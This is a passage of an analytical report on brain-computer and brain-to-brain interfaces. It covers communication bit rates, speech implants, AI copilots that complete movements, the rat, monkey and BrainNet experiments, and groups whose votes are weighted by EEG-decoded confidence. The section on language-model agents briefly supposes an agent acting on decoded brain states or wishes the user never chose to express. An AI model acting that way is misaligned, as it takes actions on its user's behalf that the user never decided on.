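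*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that two earlier speech implants were faster, reaching 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 with one of 125,000. Neither figure is for everyday conversation over months, which makes the later, slower result more impressive.

His cursor reached 2.9 bits per second on a grid of 196 small tiles, or roughly one correct tile every two and a half seconds. An eye tracker reached 0.8 on the same grid. With 36 larger tiles, however, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the cursor, and it requires no surgery.

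| Channel | People tested | Speed and accuracy | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | Many | 160 words per minute | 13 |
| Typing, advanced typist | Many | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Typing on a smartphone | Many | 36 words per minute | 3 |
| Speech implant, conversation at home | 1 | 56 words per minute; 92% of sentences at least mostly right, including those he corrected | 4.7 |
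| Speech implant, copying sentences silently | 1 | 50 words per minute; 96.5% of words right | 4.1 |
| Cursor implant, small tiles | 1 | One tile every 2.5 seconds or so | 2.9 |
| Eye tracker, same tiles | 1 | About a quarter of the implant's rate | 0.8 |
| EEG cap with an AI copilot | 4 | Two to four times the target rate without the AI | Not comparable, since the AI supplies part of the movement |

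The rates for speech and text use the shortcut above and make no deduction for errors.

The evidence comes from very few people. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found 15 studies of implants that penetrate the cortex, covering 29 cases. But the hardware is improving. The man with ALS needs a cable through his skin and about 20 minutes of help from carers each day before he can start. In September 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that the first participant in its trial had spoken in real time through a fully implanted device and used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Its wire runs under the skin to a wireless transmitter in her chest, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*. The company plans to enrol ten people.

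### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. It argues that slow fingers are not the cause of the "bandwidth problem" that Musk says people have with computers. Musk has said that a faster interface would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

The method counts how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variation that doesn't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. A typist at 120 words per minute produces ten characters a second, which at one bit each is 10 bits per second.

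Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded separates thinking from moving, because competitors memorise the cube before turning it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorising one takes in 65 bits. A record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend roughly as long inspecting the cube as turning it, which suggests that the hands are not the slow part. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached 18 bits per second.

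The senses take in far more information than behaviour uses. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-detecting cones in one eye at 1.6 billion bits per second, about a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. Even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit around 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the same rate as through a telephone.

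The figure of ten is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. It gives 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages, and much of that gap depends on how predictable one assumes language to be. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle puts the ceiling at under 50, even though he runs Paradromics, which sells interfaces with high data rates and would benefit from a higher figure. That ceiling would allow a few-fold improvement on typing, but not the thousandfold gains that talk of merging with AI tends to suggest.

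A more serious reply is that all these measurements come from people acting through their bodies. Perhaps plans and meanings form much faster inside, and the body slows them down. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that nobody has measured this internal stream, but gives two reasons to doubt that it is much faster than behaviour. First, complicated behaviour doesn't require fast decisions. Somebody solving a cube decides "turn this face" a few times a second, and practised movements, reflexes and the mechanics of the cube do the rest. Second, mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms have hardly changed, perhaps because muscles work at much the same speed in every mammal and the brain has to match that speed.

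The second reason is suggestive at best, because brains that had little use for faster decisions might still have been able to make them. But people who expect very large gains from more electrodes are relying on a stream that nobody has observed.

For a collective, the fact that people attend to one thing at a time may matter more than the exact number. At a party, people follow one conversation and lose the others, although their ears pick up all of them. Chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time. Four people with perfect links to one another would still each have to choose whom to listen to.

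### Sending a pulse and sending a thought

Besides flashes and twitches, stimulation can produce a sense of touch, using tiny currents in the part of the cortex that handles sensation from the skin. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in 2021 that a paralysed man's time on a set of grasping tasks with a robotic arm fell from about 21 seconds to 10 when sensors on the robot's hand made him feel contact in his own.

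The vision that implants produce is cruder. Stimulating one electrode in the visual cortex tends to produce a spot of light, and stimulating several together can form a simple shape. In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could identify some letters. Neuralink has so far put its visual implant into a blind cat and lists the human trial as upcoming.

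Any of these sensations can carry a message in code. If a person could tell eight different flashes apart with 90% accuracy, at one flash every two seconds, the earlier calculation gives 1.1 bits per second, or about 13 words per minute with an ideal code. By Zheng and Meister's figures, reading a screen delivers at least 25 times as many bits, so the code is worth using only when someone's eyes and ears are busy or don't work. Zheng and Meister suggest that even for blind people, a computer that describes the scene aloud may be more useful than raw image data sent into the visual system. That seems right for finding a door or reading a label, but less so for catching a ball.

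A receiver only has to notice a pulse, but to send a thought without a code, researchers would first have to find the pattern of activity that amounts to it in the receiver's brain. Researchers can train a decoder to read brain activity because they know the right answer, which is the sentence on the screen. To train a device that writes to the brain, they would need to pair patterns of stimulation with thoughts, so they would have to stimulate the brain and ask the person what came to mind. With 256 electrodes that are each either on or off, there are about 10<sup>77</sup> patterns to try. Most would presumably produce nothing that the person could describe. Researchers would probably also have to repeat the search for each person, because people form their idea of a bridge, for example, from different bridges.

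Jiang makes a related argument about skills. Copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex to another's would help only if it also suited the second pianist's hands, muscle control, hearing and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge might be easier to write into a brain. It might, since facts don't have to suit a particular person's body. But language already conveys facts between very different brains because each listener builds the idea from what she knows, and a direct link would have to build the idea for her.

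### When an AI completes the movement

If the channel is narrow, an AI copilot can reduce how much the user needs to send through it by guessing the user's goal and carrying out the rest of the action. Fernández points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that much of what people do with a cursor or a robotic arm is predictable once the goal is known. For example, if a hand is heading for a glass, the remaining movements are much the same every time.

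Jonathan Kao's group at UCLA tested this with EEG caps on four people, three without impairments and one paralysed from the waist down (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). The participants steered a cursor or a robotic arm by attempting movements, such as moving the left or right leg. A decoder turned the EEG into a direction, which the copilot combined with the recent history of control, knowledge of the task and, for the arm, a camera's view of the table.

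In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets and stay on it for half a second. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that with the AI copilot, the unimpaired participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast on average and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. In the arm task, participants had to pick up a block and put it on a cross. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) lists how many single-block trials succeeded.

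| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

A longer test required placing four blocks in a set order. The paralysed man could not do it alone, but with the copilot he finished in about six and a half minutes, with a success rate of 93%. That rate probably counts blocks rather than trials, since he did seven trials and 93% fits 26 of 28 blocks but no whole number out of seven. It is far above his 10 out of 32 on single-block trials partly because the rules differed. A single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, while in the longer test he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

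The copilot did all the fine work. The robot grasped or released automatically whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of a block or cross, and neighbouring blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart. He only had to convey which block and which cross came next. If each is used once, there are 24 possible orders for the blocks and 24 for the crosses, or 576 combinations, which is about 9.2 bits. Over six and a half minutes, that is roughly 0.02 bits per second. His brain signals did more than this minimum because he also had to steer the arm and recover from mistakes, but he could have given the same order aloud in one sentence.

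Still, the AI didn't do the task without him. If a trial specified one of four blocks and one of four crosses, random choices would succeed one time in 16, or about twice in 32 trials, and he succeeded ten times. The researchers also checked that the decoder wasn't simply tracking people's eye movements. During training they put each instruction at a random place on the screen, so that looking at a target gave the decoder no information about the right movement, and they could not predict the target's position from the decoder's internal state better than chance. A more direct way to separate his contribution from the AI's would be to run the same copilot on scrambled brain signals and count how many blocks end up in the right place.

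The results come from people whose signals suited the system. Two others with spinal injuries tried it for a day and stopped because attempting to move their legs didn't change their EEG enough. Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept and notes that the tasks were not meant to resemble daily life. A kitchen has many more than four objects, often close together, so the copilot would more often have to choose between plausible goals. Its mistakes would be harder to detect because the arm would move as smoothly towards the wrong object as towards the right one.

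### Language-model agents behind the decoder

Chen and colleagues want to extend the copilot from movements to whole tasks. They propose "brain-agent collaboration", in which an AI agent built on a language model would receive the decoder's output. The agent could interpret an ambiguous signal, plan several steps, use software tools and learn the user's habits.

Their position paper draws on modest systems. In one, the user spells a request by looking at letters that flicker at different rates. An EEG cap detects which letter the user is looking at, and an agent redesigns the menu to suit the request. Another, NeuroChat, is a tutoring program that estimates a learner's engagement from EEG and makes the material easier or harder.

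Choosing a message that an agent has drafted could take far fewer bits than spelling one out. If an agent offers the relief team's supply officer eight drafts, picking one takes 2.25 bits at 90% accuracy, while spelling out a ten-word message takes about 50 bits. But choosing works only if the message she wants is on the list. The list would probably include a request for more diesel, but probably not the doctor's news that a hospital generator will fail at midnight. Unexpected news like that is the main reason to ask a person at all.

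Chen and colleagues take seriously the objection that agents would give users more work. Language models sometimes produce text that is fluent but false, and a user with a narrow channel would have to watch constantly for errors and could correct them only slowly. Chen and colleagues answer that agents can report how confident they are, ask when a signal is unclear and learn from corrections. These measures would help, but answering each question uses some of the channel's capacity. A yes-or-no answer at 90% accuracy carries only about half a bit. Checking everything would therefore use up much of the time an agent saves, but an agent that rarely checks will sometimes act on a wish the user never had.

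### Whether the interface, the brain or the meaning is the bottleneck

When someone cannot speak or type, the interface limits how fast they can communicate. The man with ALS communicates at about a third of the speed of ordinary speech, and better electrodes and decoders should narrow the gap. A collective that used them could include, on nearly equal terms, people it would otherwise leave out. This doesn't require merging minds, and it is the best-supported reason for using BMIs in a mixed team.

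For healthy people, the limit on how fast they can communicate is mostly in the brain. Four of them together contribute perhaps 40 bits per second whether they talk, type or wear implants, while AI agents can exchange whole documents in a second. Even with a faster link, most of the traffic in a human-AI collective would therefore pass between agents, and its designers would have to choose the few questions worth a person's attention.

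A separate limit is that the meaning of the signals can be unclear, and faster reading makes this worse. Jiang distinguishes a brain state that a machine can decode from what a person has chosen to express. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, have decided not to say it, or have just heard somebody else say it. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn't Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant Turned Her Thoughts* reports that Angle told the New York Times his company's implant picks up words whether the user tries to say them, imagines them or just hears them. A speech device has to tell these cases apart, and his colleagues report that they can.

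A person can confirm only so many decoded states per second, and more electrodes will produce more states to confirm. A collective would have to either wait for people to confirm what it had read, which would bring back the old speed limit, or act on things nobody had decided to say. If it didn't wait, the relief team's program might detect that the doctor was leaning towards the valley and send the crew there just before the hospital rang and she changed her mind.

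## Experiments that link brain to brain

Since 2013, researchers have linked the brains of rats, monkeys and people, mostly in groups of two to four, using two designs that are easy to confuse. In a pooled design, a computer records from several brains and combines the signals into one output, such as the movement of a cursor, but doesn't stimulate any of the brains. A brain-to-brain interface records from one brain and stimulates another, so information passes between them.

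Either way, the signal goes through a computer, which could usually have lit a lamp, sounded a tone or moved the cursor itself. Few experiments tested this for comparison, but some produced enough data to estimate how well an ordinary signal would have worked.

### One rat's choice, another rat's brain

Miguel Nicolelis's group at Duke University published its first link between two rats' brains in February 2013, in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*. Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues paired sender rats with receiver rats in separate boxes. Each box had two levers, and a light showed the sender which one to press for water. Electrodes in the sender's motor cortex recorded its neurons' spikes as it pressed. The more spikes a program counted, the more electrical pulses it sent into the receiver's motor cortex. The receiver had learned in training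 that many pulses meant the right lever and few meant the left. If it pressed the same lever as the sender, it got water and the sender got a second drink.

The three senders chose correctly 96% of the time and the four receivers 64%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers unplugged the stimulation cable and left everything else running, the receivers' accuracy fell to chance, so they had been relying on the pulses. In a second task, senders used their whiskers to judge whether a gap was narrow or wide, and receivers scored 62%. They did equally well when the sender was in Brazil and the receiver in North Carolina.

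The lever task also shows how well simpler signals work. The senders were following a light, and in training the receivers had followed clean pulses that the computer generated without input from another brain. The last column below gives the result of the previous section's information formula for a choice between two options.

| What told the rat which lever to press | Correct choices | Bits per choice |
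|---|---|---|
| A light above the lever | 96% | 0.75 |
| Clean pulses from the computer | 79% | 0.25 |
| Pulses based on another rat's brain activity | 64% | 0.06 |

A switch under the sender's lever could have triggered the clean pulses, and the researchers used a similar arrangement to set up each session. Reading the choice from the sender's brain made the receivers less accurate, and a light in the receiver's box would probably have made them more accurate than either method.

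Pais-Vieira and colleagues nevertheless think the two brains formed a "complex system", because both rats behaved differently once they were paired. Senders in the lever task took about 20 seconds to respond instead of 15, while receivers became slightly faster. After a receiver's mistake, senders responded sooner and their brain signals became clearer. But the link ran in one direction, and the only feedback senders got was extra water. Rats may change their pace whenever a second drink arrives on only some trials. Giving senders the extra drink at random would test whether the partner mattered.

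### Four rats that sorted pulses

Two years later the group connected more animals in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015). Each rat had electrodes in the touch cortex on both sides of its brain. A computer stimulated one side and recorded the response on the other. The computer took this brain activity as the answer, so the rats didn't have to press anything.

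In the simplest task, all four rats felt the same burst of pulses and got water if the brain activity of at least three of them rose and fell with that of the rest. They succeeded in 58% of trials, compared with 46% by coincidence when there were no pulses. They needed to be awake and to expect a reward. However, they exchanged no brain signals in this task, as Pais-Vieira and colleagues acknowledge. The measure of brain activity also tracks whisking and licking, so thirsty rats that had learned to lick after the pulses could have synchronized without communicating.

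The next task was to tell two patterns of pulses apart. Every rat received the same pattern, and a program classified it from the neurons of all four. The program was right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for single rats. Pooling the rats' signals would by itself produce much of this gain. If four rats were each right 61% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote, with ties broken at random, would be right about 67% of the time. The program could do better than a vote because it gave more weight to the neurons that distinguished the patterns best.

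Messages passed from rat to rat in only one task, a memory task with three animals. The computer stimulated the first rat with one of the two patterns, read its response and sent whichever pattern it had detected to the second rat. It did the same from the second rat to the third, and from the third back to the first. All four readings were right in 35% of attempts, compared with 6% for guessing and 16% for a single rat doing all four steps. That means each step was right about 77% of the time. The computer had to hold the answer between steps to know what to send next, so it could have stored the memory itself without error.

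The best-known task was weather forecasting. One rat received pulses that stood for a rise or fall in temperature, and two others received pulses for a rise or fall in air pressure. If the program read "temperature up" and "pressure down" from their responses, it sent all three rats the pattern for a higher chance of rain. Otherwise, it sent the pattern for a lower chance. The program then read the rats' responses to that pattern as the forecast, which was right 41% of the time, compared with 17% when the rats received no pulses. The rats only had to register which pulses they felt. The program contained the rule connecting temperature and pressure to rain and could have applied it directly to the weather data.

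### Monkeys that moved one arm

*Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment with three monkeys mentioned in the earlier comparison of definitions. Nicolelis's group published it on the same day as the four-rat study. The monkey experiment used a purely pooled design. Each monkey sat in a separate room and watched a virtual arm on a screen. Electrodes recorded its brain activity, a decoder estimated where it wanted the arm to go, and a computer combined the estimates.

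When two monkeys shared control, the arm moved to the average of the positions decoded from their brain signals. In another version, one monkey controlled only horizontal movement and the other only vertical. Over three weeks, each monkey's brain signals came to represent the direction it controlled more strongly than the other direction.

With three monkeys, the arm moved in three dimensions. Each animal saw a flat view and controlled two of the dimensions, sharing control of each equally with one other monkey. The group succeeded in 20% of trials in the first session and 78% in the eleventh. If one monkey stopped contributing, the other two could still reach the target by producing larger movements. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the improvement to teamwork, since the monkeys had all practised extensively on their own and the decoders did not become more accurate for any one animal.

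The monkeys coordinated through the screen, because no device sent signals into their brains. Each one saw the arm respond to its own brain signals and, without knowing it, to those of the others. One pair used joysticks for four weeks before switching to brain control. At first, one monkey began to move about 200 milliseconds before the other, but the gap shrank steadily and was close to zero by the end of 21 sessions. The first 13 sessions used joysticks, so the monkeys had begun to synchronize their movements before their brain signals controlled the arm. They were also faster with joysticks, taking an average of 0.8 seconds to reach a target, compared with 2.2 seconds under brain control.

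One result favours brain control. In every brain-control session, but in only 3 of the 13 joystick sessions, the two monkeys' speeds matched more closely within a trial than their shared target could explain. This may be because the arm moved more slowly under brain control, which gave each monkey more time to react to how the other was moving it. Brain signals brought no practical gain for animals that can use their hands, but a shared cursor of this kind would let a paralysed team member contribute when a joystick would not.

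### The first links between people

Researchers were more cautious with people and used methods that need no surgery. As an intermediate step, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2013) linked a person to a rat, as described in *Non-Invasive Brain-to-Brain Interface (BBI)*. A volunteer looked at a flickering light on a screen. When an EEG detected the volunteer's brain responding to the flicker, a computer aimed a burst of focused ultrasound at the motor cortex of an anaesthetised rat, and the rat's tail moved.

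A team at the University of Washington demonstrated a link between two people in August 2013. In the team's fuller study, *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) tested three pairs of men with a computer game. A pirate ship fired rockets at a city, and the players had to shoot down each rocket with a cannon but let friendly supply planes through. The sender could see the game but couldn't fire. The receiver, in a building about a mile away, couldn't see the game but had his hand on a touchpad that fired the cannon.

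To fire, the sender imagined moving his right hand. This weakened the mu rhythm in his EEG, which moved a cursor up to a target. The computer then sent a command over the internet to a magnetic stimulator above the receiver's motor cortex. The pulse made his wrist jerk upwards, and as his hand fell back it pressed the touchpad.

In control rounds, the researchers moved the coil so that it gave an equally strong pulse but did not move the hand. They did not tell the players which rounds were controls. Moving the coil changed how the receivers performed but had no detectable effect on the senders, which is good evidence that the pulse carried the command.

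The receiver didn't have to understand the message or decide anything, because the magnetic pulse moved his hand for him. The computer also had the command before he did. His hand movement took up about 630 of the transmission's roughly 650 milliseconds, so the computer could have fired the cannon faster by itself, without the magnetic coil. For safety, the researchers left at least 20 seconds between pulses, which limited the link to 0.05 bits per second.

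*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) reported another early link between people, but it worked offline and had no back-and-forth. The Washington team added an exchange in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (Stocco, Prat and colleagues, 2015). One person chose questions on a touchscreen to try to work out which object another had in mind. The other answered yes or no through an EEG, and the answer was delivered by stimulating the questioner's visual cortex. This time the receiver had to notice and use the signal, although the questions were still sent by touchscreen.

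Other experiments added a return signal or used different equipment. Mashat, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Human-to-human closed-loop control*, used magnetic stimulation to move the receiver's hand. Electrical activity in the receiver's arm then triggered stimulation of a muscle in the sender's arm, rather than of the sender's brain. Six pairs took part, and response accuracy was 85% when a person controlled the loop. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans*, used focused ultrasound to stimulate the brain area for sensation in the left or right hand, depending on which hand the sender had imagined moving.

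Ultrasound is harder to compare with ordinary signals because the equipment makes a quiet beep that can activate the brain's hearing pathways, according to a Carnegie Mellon University account of more recent research. Researchers therefore have to rule out that the receiver is simply responding to the beep.

### BrainNet

The Washington team's largest network joined three people. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) tested five groups, each with two senders and a receiver in separate rooms. The groups played a simplified version of Tetris, in which a block falls towards a line with gaps. The receiver had to decide whether the block needed rotating by 180 degrees to fill the gaps, but could see only the block. The senders could also see the line.

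1. *The senders choose.* Each sender's screen has a light on either side. The one for "yes, rotate" flickers 17 times a second and the one for "no" flickers 15 times. The sender looks at one of them, and the visual cortex responds at the same rate.
2. *The EEG detects the choice.* An electrode at the back of the head picks up this response. For up to ten seconds, a program compares the strength of the signal at the two rates and moves a cursor towards "yes" or "no".
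3. *The answer travels.* The sender's computer passes it over the internet to the receiver's.
4. *A magnetic pulse delivers it.* A coil sends a one-millisecond pulse into the receiver's visual cortex. For "yes", the pulse is strong enough to make the receiver see a flash. For "no", it is too weak. The other sender's answer follows eight seconds later, to keep the stimulation within safety limits, and the screen shows whose answer is arriving.
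5. *The receiver decides.* The receiver weighs the two answers and looks at one of two flickering lights, which a second EEG system reads in the same way.

The block then dropped halfway, and everyone saw its new position. The senders could send fresh advice, and the receiver could rotate the block again. This second round let the group correct a mistake, but also spoil a block that was already in the right position. The block ended up right only if the receiver's second decision was right, whatever had happened before. The first round could still help by giving the receiver more evidence.

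The five groups placed the block correctly in an average of 13 out of 16 trials (81.25%), where guessing would give half. They did this even though the researchers had made one sender in each group unreliable. In ten of the 16 trials, the software made sure the receiver got the wrong answer from that sender in both rounds.

Nobody told the receivers which sender was unreliable, but they learned to follow the better one. Jiang and colleagues divided each session into four blocks of four trials and measured how closely the receivers' decisions matched each sender's. The match with the reliable sender grew steeply over the session, while the match with the unreliable one did not. Each block contained only 20 decisions across all receivers, so the result shows how the group learned on average but is weak evidence about any one person.

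The receivers could learn this because they saw at the end of each trial whether the block had fitted. They needed only to compare that outcome with each sender's flash, or lack of one. They could have made the same comparison with two lamps marked "sender 1" and "sender 2". The experiment shows that people can judge a source by its record when its messages arrive through the brain, but not that they can sense anything about the sender through the link.

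### A yes or no, compared with speech

If the groups' score of 81.25% stands in for the accuracy of one message, the formula gives 0.30 of the one bit that a perfect yes or no would carry:

1 + 0.8125 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.8125 + 0.1875 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.1875 = 0.30

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the receivers' decisions depended on each sender's. They found 0.34 bits for the reliable sender and 0.05 for the unreliable one. Small samples inflate such figures, in this case by about 0.045 bits, which is nearly all of the unreliable sender's figure but only a small part of the reliable sender's.

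Saying "yes" or "no" takes about 0.375 seconds at an ordinary 160 words per minute. The table assumes that a listener mishears one word in a hundred. The BrainNet figure includes only the ten seconds for reading the sender's choice, not the gap between pulses.

| How the yes or no travels | Time | Accuracy | Bits per message | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainNet, with one sender sabotaged | 10 seconds | 81.25% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
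| BrainNet, if it made no errors | 10 seconds | 100% | 1 | 0.1 |
| A spoken word | 0.375 seconds | 99% | 0.92 | 2.5 |

Speech is about 80 times as fast as BrainNet was in the experiment, and would still be about 25 times as fast as an error-free version. It would also let the sender add "but only a half turn" or "I'm not sure".

BrainNet compares just as poorly with a button. The EEG detected which of two lights the senders were attending to, not the thought "rotate", and an eye tracker or a pair of buttons could have collected the same answer. The receiver's computer already had that answer when it triggered the pulse and could have shown it on the screen. Jiang and colleagues compared BrainNet with guessing, not with any of these alternatives. BrainNet's contribution was to show that one person can receive messages through brain stimulation and reply through an EEG without moving a hand.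 This might help someone who can neither move nor use their ordinary senses, but all 15 participants were healthy.

### Why the researchers expect more

The researchers know that their links are slow. The Washington team called the early experiments "simple proofs of concept" in Scientific American's *We Can Now Send Thoughts Directly between Brains*, but they have several reasons for continuing.

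Rao and colleagues point out that people know things they cannot put into words. A violinist can't tell a beginner exactly how to place and move each finger, because that knowledge isn't conscious. Scientific ideas and feelings can also be hard to express, and people may not share a language. A direct link might transfer such knowledge "in the form of the neural code". This would be an advantage over a lamp or a button, but the human experiments did not attempt it. In all of them, the sender could easily have put the message into words, and the receiver either knew what the signal meant or simply moved when the pulse arrived.

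A rat experiment comes closer. According to the review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (2019), Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity from the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, while trained rats did a short-term memory task. They used this activity to stimulate the brains of rats that had not learned the task, and those rats performed better. If the stimulation conveyed something the first rats had learned, it did more than a prearranged code could. It might instead have given the untrained rats a cue that they learned to use, as in the lever task, or made them more alert. Stimulating them with activity from the wrong trials would help distinguish these possibilities.

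In the four-rat study, accuracy rose with the number of neurons recorded and had not levelled off, so Nicolelis's group expects electrodes that record more neurons to make each message more reliable. A yes-or-no message would still carry at most one bit.

The group's hopes for computing are harder to support. In 2013, Pais-Vieira and colleagues suggested that a grid of connected brains could become an "organic computer" and solve problems that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve. Their 2015 tasks used simple logic that any digital computer can handle. By then the group expected Brainets to be better suited to problems that animals face in their natural environments. That is more reasonable, but the experiments did not include such a problem.

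Jiang and colleagues wanted BrainNet to read more from each sender by using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain. They also suggested stimulating brain areas that handle concepts, so that a pulse could convey a meaning instead of a flash of light. But as discussed in the previous section, nobody knows which patterns of stimulation would produce a given thought.

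### Work since BrainNet

Later experiments have added new kinds of links without making the messages much richer. *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg's Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface* (2019) describes a person steering a moving rat, which takes a stream of commands instead of a single one. *A Brain to Spine Interface for Transferring Artificial Sensory Information* (2020) again used rats that judged a gap with their whiskers, but delivered the signal to the receiver's spinal cord. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* (2021) connected an animal's brain to a person's to send a much more complex signal.

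From 2024 to 2026, the clearest progress has been in the components of a brain-to-brain link. Pecchia reports that Bin He's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon combined EEG reading with focused ultrasound in 25 people. Each person was connected only to a computer, but a brain-to-brain interface needs the same two channels. Carnegie Mellon University reports that a later study there, with 27 people, found that ultrasound can subtly influence brain activity without directly making neurons fire. If so, ultrasound may be better at adjusting how the brain responds than at delivering a distinct message. NC State's *Brain-to-Brain Interfacing* describes plans to send signals related to pain and mental workload. Workload would be more useful to a team than another yes-or-no signal because people often misjudge how overloaded a colleague is. However, a number on a screen could also convey it.

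There are no well-known replications of BrainNet, or experiments with a larger human network or an AI agent as a member, although some may exist. Adding an agent would be technically easy. A program could take a sender's place and trigger the same pulse, and the receiver would see the same flash. BrainNet came close, because its software replaced many of one sender's answers with wrong ones, which the receivers could discover only by watching how the blocks fell.

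## Groups of people and a machine that decide by pooled confidence

A collaborative BMI applies the pooled design of the monkey experiments to a group of people. Researchers have mostly used it for fast yes-or-no judgements. One experiment at the University of Essex added a face-recognition program as a voting member, and it is probably the closest thing tested so far to the imagined relief team.

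### Reading confidence instead of the choice

Early collaborative BMIs for people tried to read their choices directly from the brain. In one experiment, up to 20 people looked at briefly flashed pictures of cars and faces, and a program used their combined EEG to work out which they had seen. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014) reports that it took seven people with EEG caps to match the accuracy of one person pressing a button. EEG decoders often misread a person's intended choice, while a button press almost always records it correctly.

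Riccardo Poli's group at Essex therefore lets people press a button and uses the EEG only to weight their votes, as in the relief team example. To train each person's decoder, the group labels a few hundred practice decisions, marking the correct ones "confident" and the wrong ones "not confident". The labels are imperfect because a lucky guess counts as confident. The decoder learns to distinguish the two using about 1.5 seconds of EEG around the button press. Some versions also use the response time, since people tend to answer faster when they are right.

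Researchers can also average everyone's raw signals or feed them all into a single decoder, but *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* reports that combining the outputs of separate decoders often works best.

### Shapes, polar bears and helmets

In the 2014 study, ten people saw two sets of three shapes in quick succession and decided whether the sets matched. Individuals were wrong 12.5% of the time on average. A majority vote of all ten was wrong 3.79% of the time, and a vote weighted by brain signals was wrong 2.67% of the time. These two group results come from a single group that made 224 decisions, so the majority vote made 8.5 errors and the weighted vote made 6, counting a tie as half an error. Weighting votes by response time alone, which requires only a mouse, gave 7 errors.

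*Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017) compared confidence decoded from EEG and response time with the confidence people reported. Ten people saw an Arctic scene for a quarter of a second and decided whether there was a polar bear among the penguins. Groups of two, four, six and eight made better decisions with decoded confidence than with reported confidence. Groups of three and nine did equally well with either, and groups of five and seven did worse with decoded confidence.

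Even-sized groups perform differently from odd-sized ones because they can tie, and a majority rule must then break the tie at random. In a pair, this cancels the benefit of the second person. Pairs in the 2014 study had exactly the same error rate as individuals under the majority rule, but it fell to 9.74% when EEG and response time determined the weight of each person's vote.

Self-reported confidence can break ties too, but participants reported it in steps of ten percentage points, so two people who disagreed could both say 80% and leave the group tied. Two decoders almost never produce the same number, so part of the decoder's advantage may come from its finer scale.

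In *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021), one group of ten watched a video of a simulated walk down a dark corridor, and another watched a video of the approach to a military outpost at night. Both had to decide whether a figure was wearing a helmet or a cap. The program gave a group answer as soon as the first member voted and revised it every tenth of a second as more votes and confidence reports came in. Accuracy rose quickly and usually levelled off before everyone had finished, so a group under time pressure would lose little accuracy by not waiting for its slowest members.

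### How much a confident vote should count

From 2017, the Essex studies weighted each vote by the estimated probability itself. This is simple, but it gives unsure members too much influence. Suppose two members say no, each with 60% confidence, and a third says yes with 90% confidence. Adding up the confidence gives 1.2 for no and 0.9 for yes, so the group says no.

To check that, suppose that each member is right as often as their confidence suggests, whichever answer is true, and that their errors are independent.

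- If the true answer is yes, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If the true answer is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The votes are four times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, yes now has an 80% chance of being right. The group has therefore chosen the less likely answer.

The best rule weights each vote by its log-odds, where *c* is the member's confidence:

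*w* = ln [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

A confidence of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20 and a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.41, so Yes now wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The rule uses logarithms because independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying. A member at 50% is only guessing and appropriately gets a weight of zero under this rule, but gets half a vote under the Essex rule. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* points out that other weights can be just as good. In this example, any weights that give the confident member more than half the total lead to the same decisions.

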